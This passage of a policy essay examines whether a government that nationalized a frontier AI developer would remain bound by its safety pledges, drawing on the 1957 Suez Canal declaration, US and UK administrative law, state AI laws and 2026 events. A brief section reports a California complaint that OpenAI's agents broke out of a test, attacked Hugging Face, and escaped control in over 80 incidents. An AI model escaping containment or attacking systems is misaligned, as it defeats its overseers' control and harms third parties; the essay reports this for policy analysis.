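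Like a signatory changing its approach under the Seoul commitments, Egypt could change the Canal Code but had to disclose the change. A shipowner who thought a change broke one of Egypt's promises could also take the matter to arbitrators, whereas someone who thinks an AI company has weakened its safety framework can only read the company's explanation.

### Registration and the Court

Egypt made its intention to be bound much clearer than France did in 1974. It wrote in the last paragraph of its declaration that the text, with its obligations, "constitutes an international instrument". It also asked the UN to register the declaration under Article 102 of the Charter, which covers treaties and international agreements.

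When a state registered a text, the UN followed that state's own view of whether it was an international agreement, according to a note in *Middle East*, a file among the papers of Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. The UN had already registered other declarations made by a single state, such as those in which new members accepted the Charter. Registration was therefore good evidence of what Egypt intended, but it added little else and did not mean that the UN had judged the declaration to be binding.

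In the declaration, Egypt said only that it would take the steps needed to accept the Court's jurisdiction. In July it accepted compulsory jurisdiction, with effect from 24 April, on condition that the other state in a dispute had accepted it too (Fawzi 1957). The acceptance covers only disputes between parties to the 1888 Convention about what the Convention means or whether it applies. No state has ever used it to sue Egypt, and the United States and Israel could not have done so because they were not parties to the Convention.

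### Whether Egypt could take it back

The Security Council discussed the declaration on 26 April. Britain and Australia supported France's argument that Egypt could annul it unilaterally. Australia's delegate warned that if a tribunal interpreted the declaration in a way Egypt disliked, Egypt could amend the text to match its own interpretation. Cuba's delegate said that governments' declarations last only as long as the governments themselves, whereas treaties bind for their full term.

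Sweden, Iraq and the Soviet Union treated Egypt's declaration as binding. So did the Philippines, whose delegate argued in the UN Security Council's *776th Meeting* (1957) that a canal user could invoke it before any UN body once the Secretary-General accepted it for registration. He relied partly on a statement by Egypt's foreign minister, who had told the Council the previous October that an "internationally binding commitment" was the best way to keep the canal out of politics.

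Colombia's delegate took a position between these two. He thought Egypt could replace the declaration as a whole but could not withdraw its undertakings to accept arbitration and the Court's jurisdiction, because it had set no time limit on them. If he was right, a government that let an outside tribunal hear complaints about Tarn's shelved model might find it harder to withdraw from the tribunal than to change the threshold.

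The United States avoided the legal question. Its delegate said any American acceptance was provisional and American ships would pay tolls only under protest. He also complained that Egypt had not provided for organized cooperation with users. China's delegate thought experience would show what some of the provisions meant. Rodríguez Cedeño records that the members of the Suez Canal Users' Association, which the main shipping countries had formed in 1956, likewise went on using the canal without settling whether the declaration was valid.

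Several of the canal's most important users thought Egypt could cancel its promise whenever it liked. The Court's 1974 ruling, which undermined France's argument, was still many years away.

### How well Egypt kept its word

Rodríguez Cedeño found that Egypt carried out the declaration and never modified it. Contrary to Cuba's prediction, the declaration outlasted Nasser, who died in 1970. Egypt had promised to settle compensation for the nationalization by agreement or arbitration. In July 1958, after mediation by the World Bank, it agreed to pay the company's shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds. However, the canal closed to all ships for eight years after the 1967 war with Israel.

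The main exception was Israeli shipping. Egypt was already stopping Israeli ships before the nationalization, and the Security Council had condemned this in 1951. On 17 May 1957, less than a month after the declaration, Nasser's spokesman announced that no Israeli ship would pass. According to COJS's *May 17, 1957 Abdel Kader Hatem*, the spokesman cited the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and Article 10 of the 1888 Convention. Israeli ships could not use the canal until Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979.

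Egypt could argue that this did not break its promise. Article 10 allowed it to take measures for its own defence, and the declaration offered free navigation only "within the limits of" the Convention. Egypt added those words late. Its March draft, part of which appears in the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, had promised free navigation "in accordance with" the Convention. France's delegate told the Council that everyone there knew the new words meant that Egypt would interpret the Convention for itself and keep Israeli ships out.

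Egypt's interpretation was weak. Article 1, which a United Nations document of October 1956 quotes, opens the canal to every vessel "without distinction of flag", even in wartime. Article 11 says that defensive measures under Article 10 must not interfere with free use of the canal. A court might well have ruled against Egypt, but Egypt's acceptance of jurisdiction did not allow Israel to bring the case, and the states that could have brought it did not.

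A government that adopted an AI safety pledge could leave itself similar discretion. It might promise, "within the limits of" its right to self-defence, not to deploy a dangerous model, and then decide for itself that a rival's progress justified deploying it. Most people would see the government keep its promise in ordinary products, but the exception would allow the use they feared most.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

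Egypt showed that a state can nationalize a company and then take on some of its commitments without other governments signing anything. It took on the 1936 toll agreement and the two improvement programmes by naming them in its declaration. A government that took over Tarn could do the same with Tarn's safety framework, and could add a right to arbitration that Tarn had never offered.

Egypt made its promise after an invasion, and while it needed other countries to send their ships through the canal. Other governments might press a state that took over Tarn for assurances, but they would have much less influence over the United States or China than Egypt's opponents had over Egypt in 1957. Even under that pressure, Egypt refused the American proposals on verification and on changing the text.

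Egypt also had an existing treaty to build on, the 1888 Convention. The Soviet delegate defended the declaration by arguing that the Convention already guaranteed free passage and Egypt was merely confirming it. Rodríguez Cedeño allows for a similar reading, in which the declaration is part of carrying out the Convention. On that reading, the declaration is weaker evidence that a state can create a wholly new duty through a unilateral declaration. No treaty requires states to hold back AI models above a threshold. A promise about models that help people make biological weapons could build on the Biological Weapons Convention, but a promise about cyberattacks or AI self-improvement would have no equivalent treaty to build on.

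Breaches were also easy to see at Suez, because a captain knew whether the Authority had let the ship through and what it had charged. Other countries would notice if a government released Tarn's model to the public, but an intelligence agency could use the model on its own servers for months without anyone outside knowing. The shipping countries therefore needed the inspection rights that Egypt refused them far less than other governments would need access to Tarn.

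The two promises also give a government different incentives to keep them. Australia's delegate told the Council that northbound cargo through the canal had quadrupled between 1947 and 1955 and could do so again by 1972. He warned that, without a satisfactory agreement, investors would put their money into pipelines and large tankers instead. Egypt collected a toll from every ship that passed, so it made money by keeping most of its promise. It interpreted the promise most narrowly where a broader reading would have helped an enemy. A promise to leave Tarn's model unused would bring in no such revenue, and if the army wanted the model, keeping the promise would immediately conflict with the government's view of its own security.

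## How a government could adopt the pledges, and what governments have done

Egypt addressed its canal promises to other countries. A government that took over Tarn, the imaginary signatory, could also bind itself at home by formally adopting Tarn's safety framework as its own. Officials at the new public laboratory would probably pay more attention to a domestic rule than to a speech at the UN, because their superiors could discipline them for ignoring it. How long the rule lasted would depend largely on how easily the next minister or president could undo it.

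### Six ways to adopt a pledge

The table starts with the instrument that is easiest to undo.

| Instrument | How the government could undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Make another statement | Usually has no legal force at home |
| Agency policy | The head of the agency issues a new policy | Courts often treat it as guidance |
| Executive order | The President signs a new order | Normally gives outsiders no right to enforce it |
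| Regulation | The agency or minister makes a new regulation, often after a set procedure | Military matters can escape the procedure |
| Statute | The legislature repeals it | May leave the thresholds to officials |
| Term in the takeover law | The legislature repeals it | Legislators must agree on it before the takeover |

An American president can revoke an executive order at any time without giving reasons. Britain has no close equivalent to executive orders. The nearest is a minister's direction to a public corporation, where a statute allows one.

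A regulation is harder to undo in the United States because an agency must normally publish its plan to repeal one, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. But the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the comment procedure. If Tarn's models went to the Pentagon, the exemption might cover the rule meant to restrain the Pentagon's use of them. British ministers can usually replace their own regulations more easily, though the parent statute may give Parliament a role.

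Repealing an American statute requires a vote of both houses of Congress and the President's signature, or a vote to override a veto. A British government with a secure majority can repeal a statute much faster. A pledge written into the takeover law has the same legal rank as any other statute, but it applies from the moment the state gets the model. Legislators can also insist on it while the government still needs their votes for the takeover.

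### When an American agency must follow its own rules

Suppose an American agency runs Tarn and issues a policy that it will follow Tarn's framework. The best argument that the agency must obey the policy is the Accardi doctrine, which requires an agency to follow its own binding rules until it changes them.

Joseph Accardi was an Italian citizen whom the US government wanted to deport. Justice Department regulations required a board to decide his appeal using its own judgment. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included his name. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations stood, and gave Accardi a chance to prove his allegation.

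The Court applied similar reasoning to President Nixon in 1974. A regulation gave the Watergate special prosecutor the power to contest the President's claims of privilege. The Attorney General could have revoked the regulation but had not, so it still had the force of law. Under this doctrine, a government must therefore change its rule openly before departing from it. That would matter if officials wanted to use Tarn's model secretly while the old rule was still in force.

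Policy statements usually fall outside the doctrine because they explain how an agency expects to use its discretion without giving that discretion up. Courts look at the wording and at whether the agency meant to bind itself. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a Social Security handbook for staff had no legal force, even though an official had ignored its instructions and an applicant had lost benefits as a result. In 2004 the Court held that a federal land-use plan's promise to monitor off-road vehicles in part of Utah was not a binding commitment that a court could enforce, at least without clearer language in the plan.

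A safety framework resembles that land-use plan. It describes tests an organisation intends to run and decisions it expects to make, often with room for judgment. To bring Tarn's framework within the Accardi doctrine, the agency would do best to issue the thresholds as a regulation stating that it "must not" deploy a model above them.

When an agency is free to change a policy, American courts may still require it to acknowledge the change and give good reasons, if they can review the decision. The Seoul revision clause contains a similar duty, so a government that adopted the framework only as a policy might have little more obligation than Tarn did.

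### Legitimate expectation in British law

Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, British courts sometimes hold a public body to a promise that is neither a contract nor a regulation. The promise must be clear and unqualified, and breaking it must be unfair enough to count as an abuse of power.

The leading case concerns Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman whose health authority moved her and a few other patients to a new home. The authority promised that they could live there for as long as they chose, then decided to close it to save money. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise. The promise mattered greatly to a small group of people, and keeping it would mainly cost money.

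The case of the Chagos Islanders is a closer guide to national security promises. Britain had removed them from their homes in the Indian Ocean to make way for an American military base. In 2000, after the government lost in court, the Foreign Secretary announced that it would change the law to let them return to most of the islands. In 2004 the government reversed this, citing defence and cost. The House of Lords upheld the reversal by three votes to two in 2008. The majority found no clear promise of a lasting right to return, and thought the government's reasons would have justified the reversal even if there had been one.

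If a British minister said that the government "will honour" Tarn's framework, the minister's legal position would probably be closer to the Foreign Secretary's than to that of the health authority in Coughlan, because the statement would address the whole public and the government would plead national security. A written assurance giving Tarn's outside testing firm thirty days with the shelved model before anyone used it would be a stronger basis for a claim.

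British law is stricter about secret departures from a published policy. Between 2006 and 2008 the Home Office told the public that it normally released foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while it considered deporting them, but it followed a secret policy of detaining nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that this was unlawful. A British laboratory that published Tarn's thresholds and secretly applied looser ones would face the same objection, though it could avoid this by withdrawing the published version.

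### A clause for the takeover law

None of the nationalization laws discussed earlier would clearly carry a safety framework over to the state. A clause that did so could be short. In plain words, it might read:

1. From the day of the takeover, whoever controls Tarn's models must follow Tarn's safety framework as it stood on a named date, whether or not it legally bound Tarn.
2. They must not use a model above a threshold in that framework, or let anyone else use it. This applies to the armed services and intelligence agencies, and to models that Tarn has already shelved.
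3. They may make the framework stricter at any time. They may loosen it only after the legislature has seen the test results and voted for the change.
4. If the reasons for a change are secret, a named committee of the legislature must see them in full. The government must still tell the public that the framework has changed.
5. No power elsewhere in this law to cancel contracts, replace directors or give orders overrides these rules.

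The words "whether or not it legally bound Tarn" avoid the argument over whether a pledge counts as a contract, a liability or an obligation. The named date should fall before the takeover became likely, to exclude any last-minute changes to the framework by a nervous or cooperative board. The words "whoever controls" cover a share takeover as well as a business transfer, and they prevent the government from escaping the clause by moving the models to another agency.

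The clause can make outdated safety tests harder to replace. A framework from 2026 might set the threshold in terms of a test that every model passes by 2028. The government would then need a vote to adopt a better test if the new test was looser in any respect. Parliament or Congress could let an independent body approve technical replacements, but a government that appointed that body might use it to weaken the threshold.

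### What states promised in Seoul

No government has enacted anything like this clause for a safety framework. In the declaration that ten countries and the European Union issued in Seoul, the leaders "note" the companies' commitments, but in the next paragraph they "welcome" their own statement on safety science. Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge a text without endorsing it, so the declaration is too weak to count as adoption.

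On the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU planned, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this more boldly as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the states' thresholds as the counterpart of the companies' own.

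The companies and the states both had until the Paris summit. Many of the companies published safety frameworks, but the states had not agreed on shared thresholds by the summit. This is hard to call a broken promise, because the ministers had described the thresholds only as an ambition.

The ministers' text would also have applied poorly to a model controlled by a state. The ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models, and they described the weapons risk as models helping "non-state actors". If an army used Tarn's shelved model on its own servers, the model would be neither commercially nor publicly available, and the user would be a state.

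Governments did better with promises to cooperate. The leaders in Seoul wanted an international network for the science of AI safety, and that November governments launched one, which still exists under a different name. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed the partnership between their safety institutes, with plans to share information on risks and explore coordinated tests (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). These promises required little of governments and did not oblige anyone to leave a model unused.

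### The White House commitments and a revoked order

The closest American example of adoption began in July 2023, when the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release and to share information about risks with governments. More companies joined later. The White House made no promises of its own about government models.

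In October 2023 President Biden made part of the pledges a legal duty. His Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence.

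The duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation on regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finalized it. A final regulation would have stayed in force until the department repealed it, which would have taken longer than revoking an order.

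The companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 were weaker than the order but had never depended on it, so they remained in place on paper after it was revoked.

### The refusals in Paris

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity and did not deal well enough with national security.

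The United States and Britain had both joined the Seoul texts nine months before they refused to sign a new promise, and Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit. Their refusal did not break the earlier promises. Both countries had changed governments since Seoul, and Britain's official website now marks the Seoul press release as the work of the previous Conservative government. A change of government can greatly weaken a political promise even if no one withdraws it.

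### The American order of 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which concerns AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Under its voluntary scheme, developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models qualify.

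Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in such orders, the order gives no one a right they can enforce against the government. If a president adopted Tarn's framework by executive order and included the same clause, the testing firm could not rely on the order in court.

The order's history also shows how rivalry can affect a government's safety promises. In late May, the White House postponed a nearly identical draft after inviting leading AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* links the postponement to concern that the draft would make American AI less competitive. Trump signed the final order days later.

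The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government would use the voluntary scheme to impose "soft mandates". The June measures against Anthropic and OpenAI settled the question within weeks. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic through a private letter, and ChinaTalk reports that the company's model went offline the same day. The apparent trigger was worry about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was at first available only to organisations that the federal government had vetted.

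Officials finished the voluntary scheme by their deadline of 1 August but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

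### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments that day. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

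Of the nine governments, only Canada and France are home to companies that made the Seoul commitments, and each has just one. The governments most likely to gain control of a leading developer have therefore not joined.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call puts promises by states and companies in a single text. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including "during training and internal use". The signatories also accept responsibility for all actors "based on their role" in the AI ecosystem. If France took over Mistral AI, France's role would change from policymaker to developer, and other countries could argue that it now had to keep the developers' promises too. This is probably the closest any government has come to signing a takeover clause.

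The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) would be a weak basis for a complaint about a shelved model. It contains no promise to leave a model unused if it exceeds a threshold, and the governments say the Seoul commitments laid "groundwork" but do not adopt them. Signatories commit to strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a state that ran a developer could help write the standards for its own laboratory. The Élysée's version includes verification among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

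### Whether a government would keep, rewrite or drop the pledge

A government's concern for its own safety is the best reason to expect it to keep part of Tarn's promise. A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon could help someone attack the government's own citizens. The American measures of June 2026 suggest that this concern can be strong. The administration had just promised a voluntary approach, but it restricted two of the country's leading companies when it became worried about their models.

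Those measures restricted what companies could release to others. When the same government wanted to use a model itself, it gave more weight to its own freedom of action. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials also raised the possibility of using the company's software without its agreement. Anthropic's limits were terms of use rather than thresholds under the Seoul commitments, but they were also a company's promise that conflicted with what the government wanted to do.

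These events make the government more likely to rewrite the pledge than to comply with it fully or abandon it openly. The new version might keep Tarn's model from the public while allowing the army or an intelligence agency to use it. Officials could describe this as keeping the pledge if they read "deploy" narrowly.

Secrecy would push them in the same direction. The National Security Agency already has a classified process for deciding which models are dangerous enough to need special treatment. If Tarn's thresholds moved into a similar process, the government might apply them carefully, but other countries would not know what they were or when they changed. The government would also no longer be giving the public explanation that the Seoul revision clause requires.

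Rivalry gives a government a reason to drop the threshold altogether, especially if a foreign developer has already deployed a comparable model. The events of May and June 2026 are mixed evidence of how much rivalry matters. Concern about competition stopped the order only briefly, and the later restrictions went ahead even though they risked helping Chinese developers. But all of these measures slowed down companies, and a government would give up more by holding back a model that its own forces wanted.

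Concern for allies' trust seems to have had little effect on Washington so far. The government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models and left allies uncertain about the secret scheme. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes decisions about access moving out of open politics and into national security. A smaller country might behave differently. If Canada or France nationalized a developer, it would need chips, customers and test results from abroad, so breaking a promise to its partners could hurt it more. The Paris Call is some sign that such governments value a reputation for caution, although signing it required little of them.

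The record does not show what would happen to Tarn's shelved model, because none of these governments is known to have owned such a model while a promise prevented its use. Most of the evidence also comes from one country, where the main reversal followed a change of president, so it is hard to separate the state's lasting interests from the views of one administration. If an agency has quietly kept a dangerous model unused, outsiders could not give it credit because they would not know.

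No government has yet had to find out whether the staff of a leading AI company would stay after a takeover. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, draws attention to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that exists only in people's heads. A government that seized Tarn's computers without keeping its researchers might struggle to build the next model. If those researchers had joined because of the framework, the government would have a reason to keep it. Egypt would likewise have had an easier start if the canal pilots had stayed. But the shelved model already exists, and running it takes far fewer people than training a successor, so a government that cared only about that model could do without most of the staff.

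## Enforcement levers that weaken when the developer belongs to the state

A lawsuit over Tarn's Seoul pledge itself would probably fail, but Tarn still has reasons to keep the pledge. If it released the shelved model while telling customers that it followed its safety framework, a state attorney general could sue it for deception, shareholders could sue its directors, and a researcher could report it to the authorities. Each of these is an enforcement lever, a way for an outsider to make a developer keep its word or penalize it for breaking it.

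Many of these levers come from statutes, which apply only to the entities they define, usually a "person", a "corporation" or a "developer". After a share takeover, Tarn would still be a corporation, so most of the statutes would still formally cover it. Many would no longer cover it if it became a state organ, but outsiders would then gain levers they cannot use against a private company, such as requests for official records.

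### Mail sacks and the word "person"

Flamingo Industries made mail sacks for the US Postal Service. When the Postal Service ended its contract, Flamingo sued under the antitrust laws, alleging that the Postal Service had invented an emergency to give the work to cheaper foreign manufacturers without competition. Congress had allowed people to sue the Postal Service, so immunity did not block the case. But in *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Flamingo because the Postal Service is part of the US government, which is not a "person" covered by the antitrust laws.

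A government could therefore consent to lawsuits against its AI laboratory and still win them, because the statute does not cover the laboratory. The laboratory's legal form matters, though. Congress set up the Postal Service as an "independent establishment" of the executive branch. The Court remarked that if the Postal Service had been a government corporation, the Court would have had to ask whether Congress meant the antitrust laws to cover it.

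Congress partly reversed the result in 2006. It made the Postal Service a "person" under the federal ban on deceptive practices and, for products on which it competes with private firms, under the antitrust laws. A law that turned Tarn into a public body could include a one-sentence provision applying these laws to Tarn in the same way.

Antitrust law is an odd way to enforce safety pledges because it can also penalize developers for being cautious. A lawsuit in September 2026 accused four developers of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A public laboratory not subject to antitrust law could agree with its rivals to hold back dangerous models without risking such a claim.

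### Misleading statements about safety

The Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal law on deceptive business practices, allows the Commission (FTC) to act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations". The FTC cannot stop a company from openly loosening its safety framework, but it can act against one that advertises a promise it is not keeping. The FTC usually starts by obtaining an order, and the company faces large penalties if it violates that order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

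States have similar laws, and two have recently used them against OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes a suit that combines claims of deceptive trade practices and product liability. California sued on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

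California is seeking court orders, the profits from any violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If each incident were one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation, and the court orders might matter more than the money.

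If the federal government bought all of OpenAI's shares, California could still bring this case, because the company would still exist. The FTC would be in a more awkward position, since the President appoints its commissioners and would also control the company they were investigating.

If OpenAI's business became a state organ, a case under California's unfair competition law would probably fail. In 2005 the animal rights group PETA lost a claim under that law over a public milk board's advertising slogan, "Happy cows come from California", because the court held that a public body was not a "person" PETA could sue. In 1990 a federal appeals court similarly held that a state acting as a sovereign was not a "person" under the FTC Act. A public nuisance claim under California law does not require the defendant to be a "person", but the federal government's immunity would be an obstacle.

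### Lawsuits by shareholders

Shareholders can claim that a misleading statement about safety distorted the price at which they traded. They can also sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring a serious danger. In 2021 a Delaware court let a shareholder suit proceed against Boeing's directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety before two fatal 737 MAX crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Directors of an AI developer would find it hard to deny knowing about a risk described in their own framework.

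OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which would create many more shareholders who could sue. If the state took all the shares, it would remove those shareholders. If private investors kept some shares, they could still sue, although a conservatorship might stop them from suing on the company's behalf. Courts have generally held that the 2008 law gave the right to bring such suits to Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's conservator.

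A state organ has no shareholders. The Securities Exchange Act, the main American law against fraud in share trading, also excludes executive departments unless a provision specifically names them.

### California's and New York's laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 is the closest thing in American law to a duty to keep a safety framework. It applies to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek that penalty.

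The developer still chooses what to promise, and it can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without following its own safety commitments. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote the new framework for the law, and the omitted promise is the one most like paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments.

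SB 53 would still cover Tarn after a federal share takeover, but with two important exceptions. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so Tarn's framework would not have to address the army's lawful use of the model. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. This second exception could apply even without a takeover, for example if a Pentagon contract required Tarn to deliver the shelved model.

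SB 53 would probably not apply to a federal laboratory at all. It defines a developer as a "person", and Flamingo and PETA both lost because the government bodies they sued were not "persons" under the statutes they relied on. A laboratory that stopped selling its services might also fall below the revenue threshold the following year. And "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a Pentagon laboratory that let the Pentagon use its model would arguably not be deploying it.

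New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has the same revenue threshold as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

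Congress could override both laws without nationalizing a developer. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also displace state AI laws. The White House also wants preemption. According to Biometric Update, it holds that states should not regulate AI development because development crosses state lines and affects national security. None of these proposals has become law.

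A federal replacement could be much stronger against private companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July, would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that opted in could seek these penalties, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders against a developer. If the federal government owned Tarn, the Secretary would be giving orders to another part of the same administration, and the states that had opted in would be the only enforcers independent of Tarn's owner.

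### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

Courts can enforce some of OpenAI's safety promises. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, but they first obtained a set of undertakings from OpenAI.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's thresholds would allow it. A San Francisco court decides disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds a right to advance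 notice of significant governance changes.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The group also points out that the committee's members are part-time and, as far as the public can tell, have no staff of their own for this work.

The California agreement requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice "before consenting to" a change of control. If Congress took the shares by statute, the nonprofit would have nothing to consent to, so arguably it would not have to give notice. The nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and a government that wanted control would take those shares first.

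The committee's right to approve releases might last longer, because OpenAI agreed to put it in a contract between the nonprofit and the company. If the government took over OpenAI by acquiring its shares, it could own the business while a committee of private citizens kept a veto over releases. Congress would probably end that arrangement in the takeover law, but it would have to do so publicly. If the business were instead transferred to a state body, the veto would survive only if the statute also transferred the contract.

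### The European Union's approach

Unlike the American laws, the EU's AI Act expressly includes public authorities among the "providers" of AI, so becoming a state organ would not by itself take Tarn outside the Act. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

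Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed the code, while Meta refused.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. If France took over Mistral AI and kept selling its chatbot, the Act would still cover the chatbot. If only the French army used one of Mistral's systems, the exclusion would apply, as it would have before the takeover. The exclusion refers to AI "systems", while the duties on systemic risk concern "models", so a lawyer could argue that those duties would still apply. But they cover models that a provider places on the EU market, and an unreleased model running only on an army's own servers might never be placed on that market.

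### Staff, customers and money

A company can also lose money or people for breaking its word, without anyone going to court. The table compares these pressures on Tarn.

| Source of pressure | Private company | After a share takeover | State organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Can leave, or sue if their contract includes the framework | Can do the same, though the state may become the main customer | Matter little if the only user is the government |
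| Investors | Can refuse to provide more money | Matter less, because the treasury can provide it | Have no role; the legislature sets the budget |
| Insurers | Can raise prices or refuse cover | Can do the same unless the state guarantees losses | Have little influence, because governments often bear their own losses |
| Competitors for staff | Can hire people who object to a broken promise | Can do the same, and may gain from limits on public pay | Can still hire them, but secrecy duties follow the staff |

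Employees' threat to leave may be the strongest of these levers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The staff were defending their chief executive rather than a safety promise, so the episode shows that they had power but is weaker evidence that they would use it to enforce a pledge. If the state took over every leading developer in the country, employees would have fewer places to go.

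Staff can also report a broken promise without resigning. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. After a federal takeover, the federal authority might be part of the same government that had ordered the release.

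Employees of most federal agencies have comparable protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety. The Act excludes the main intelligence agencies, whose staff have weaker protection under separate rules. A researcher who moved with Tarn to the National Security Agency would therefore be less protected than one who moved to the Energy Department.

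### Records, audits and budgets

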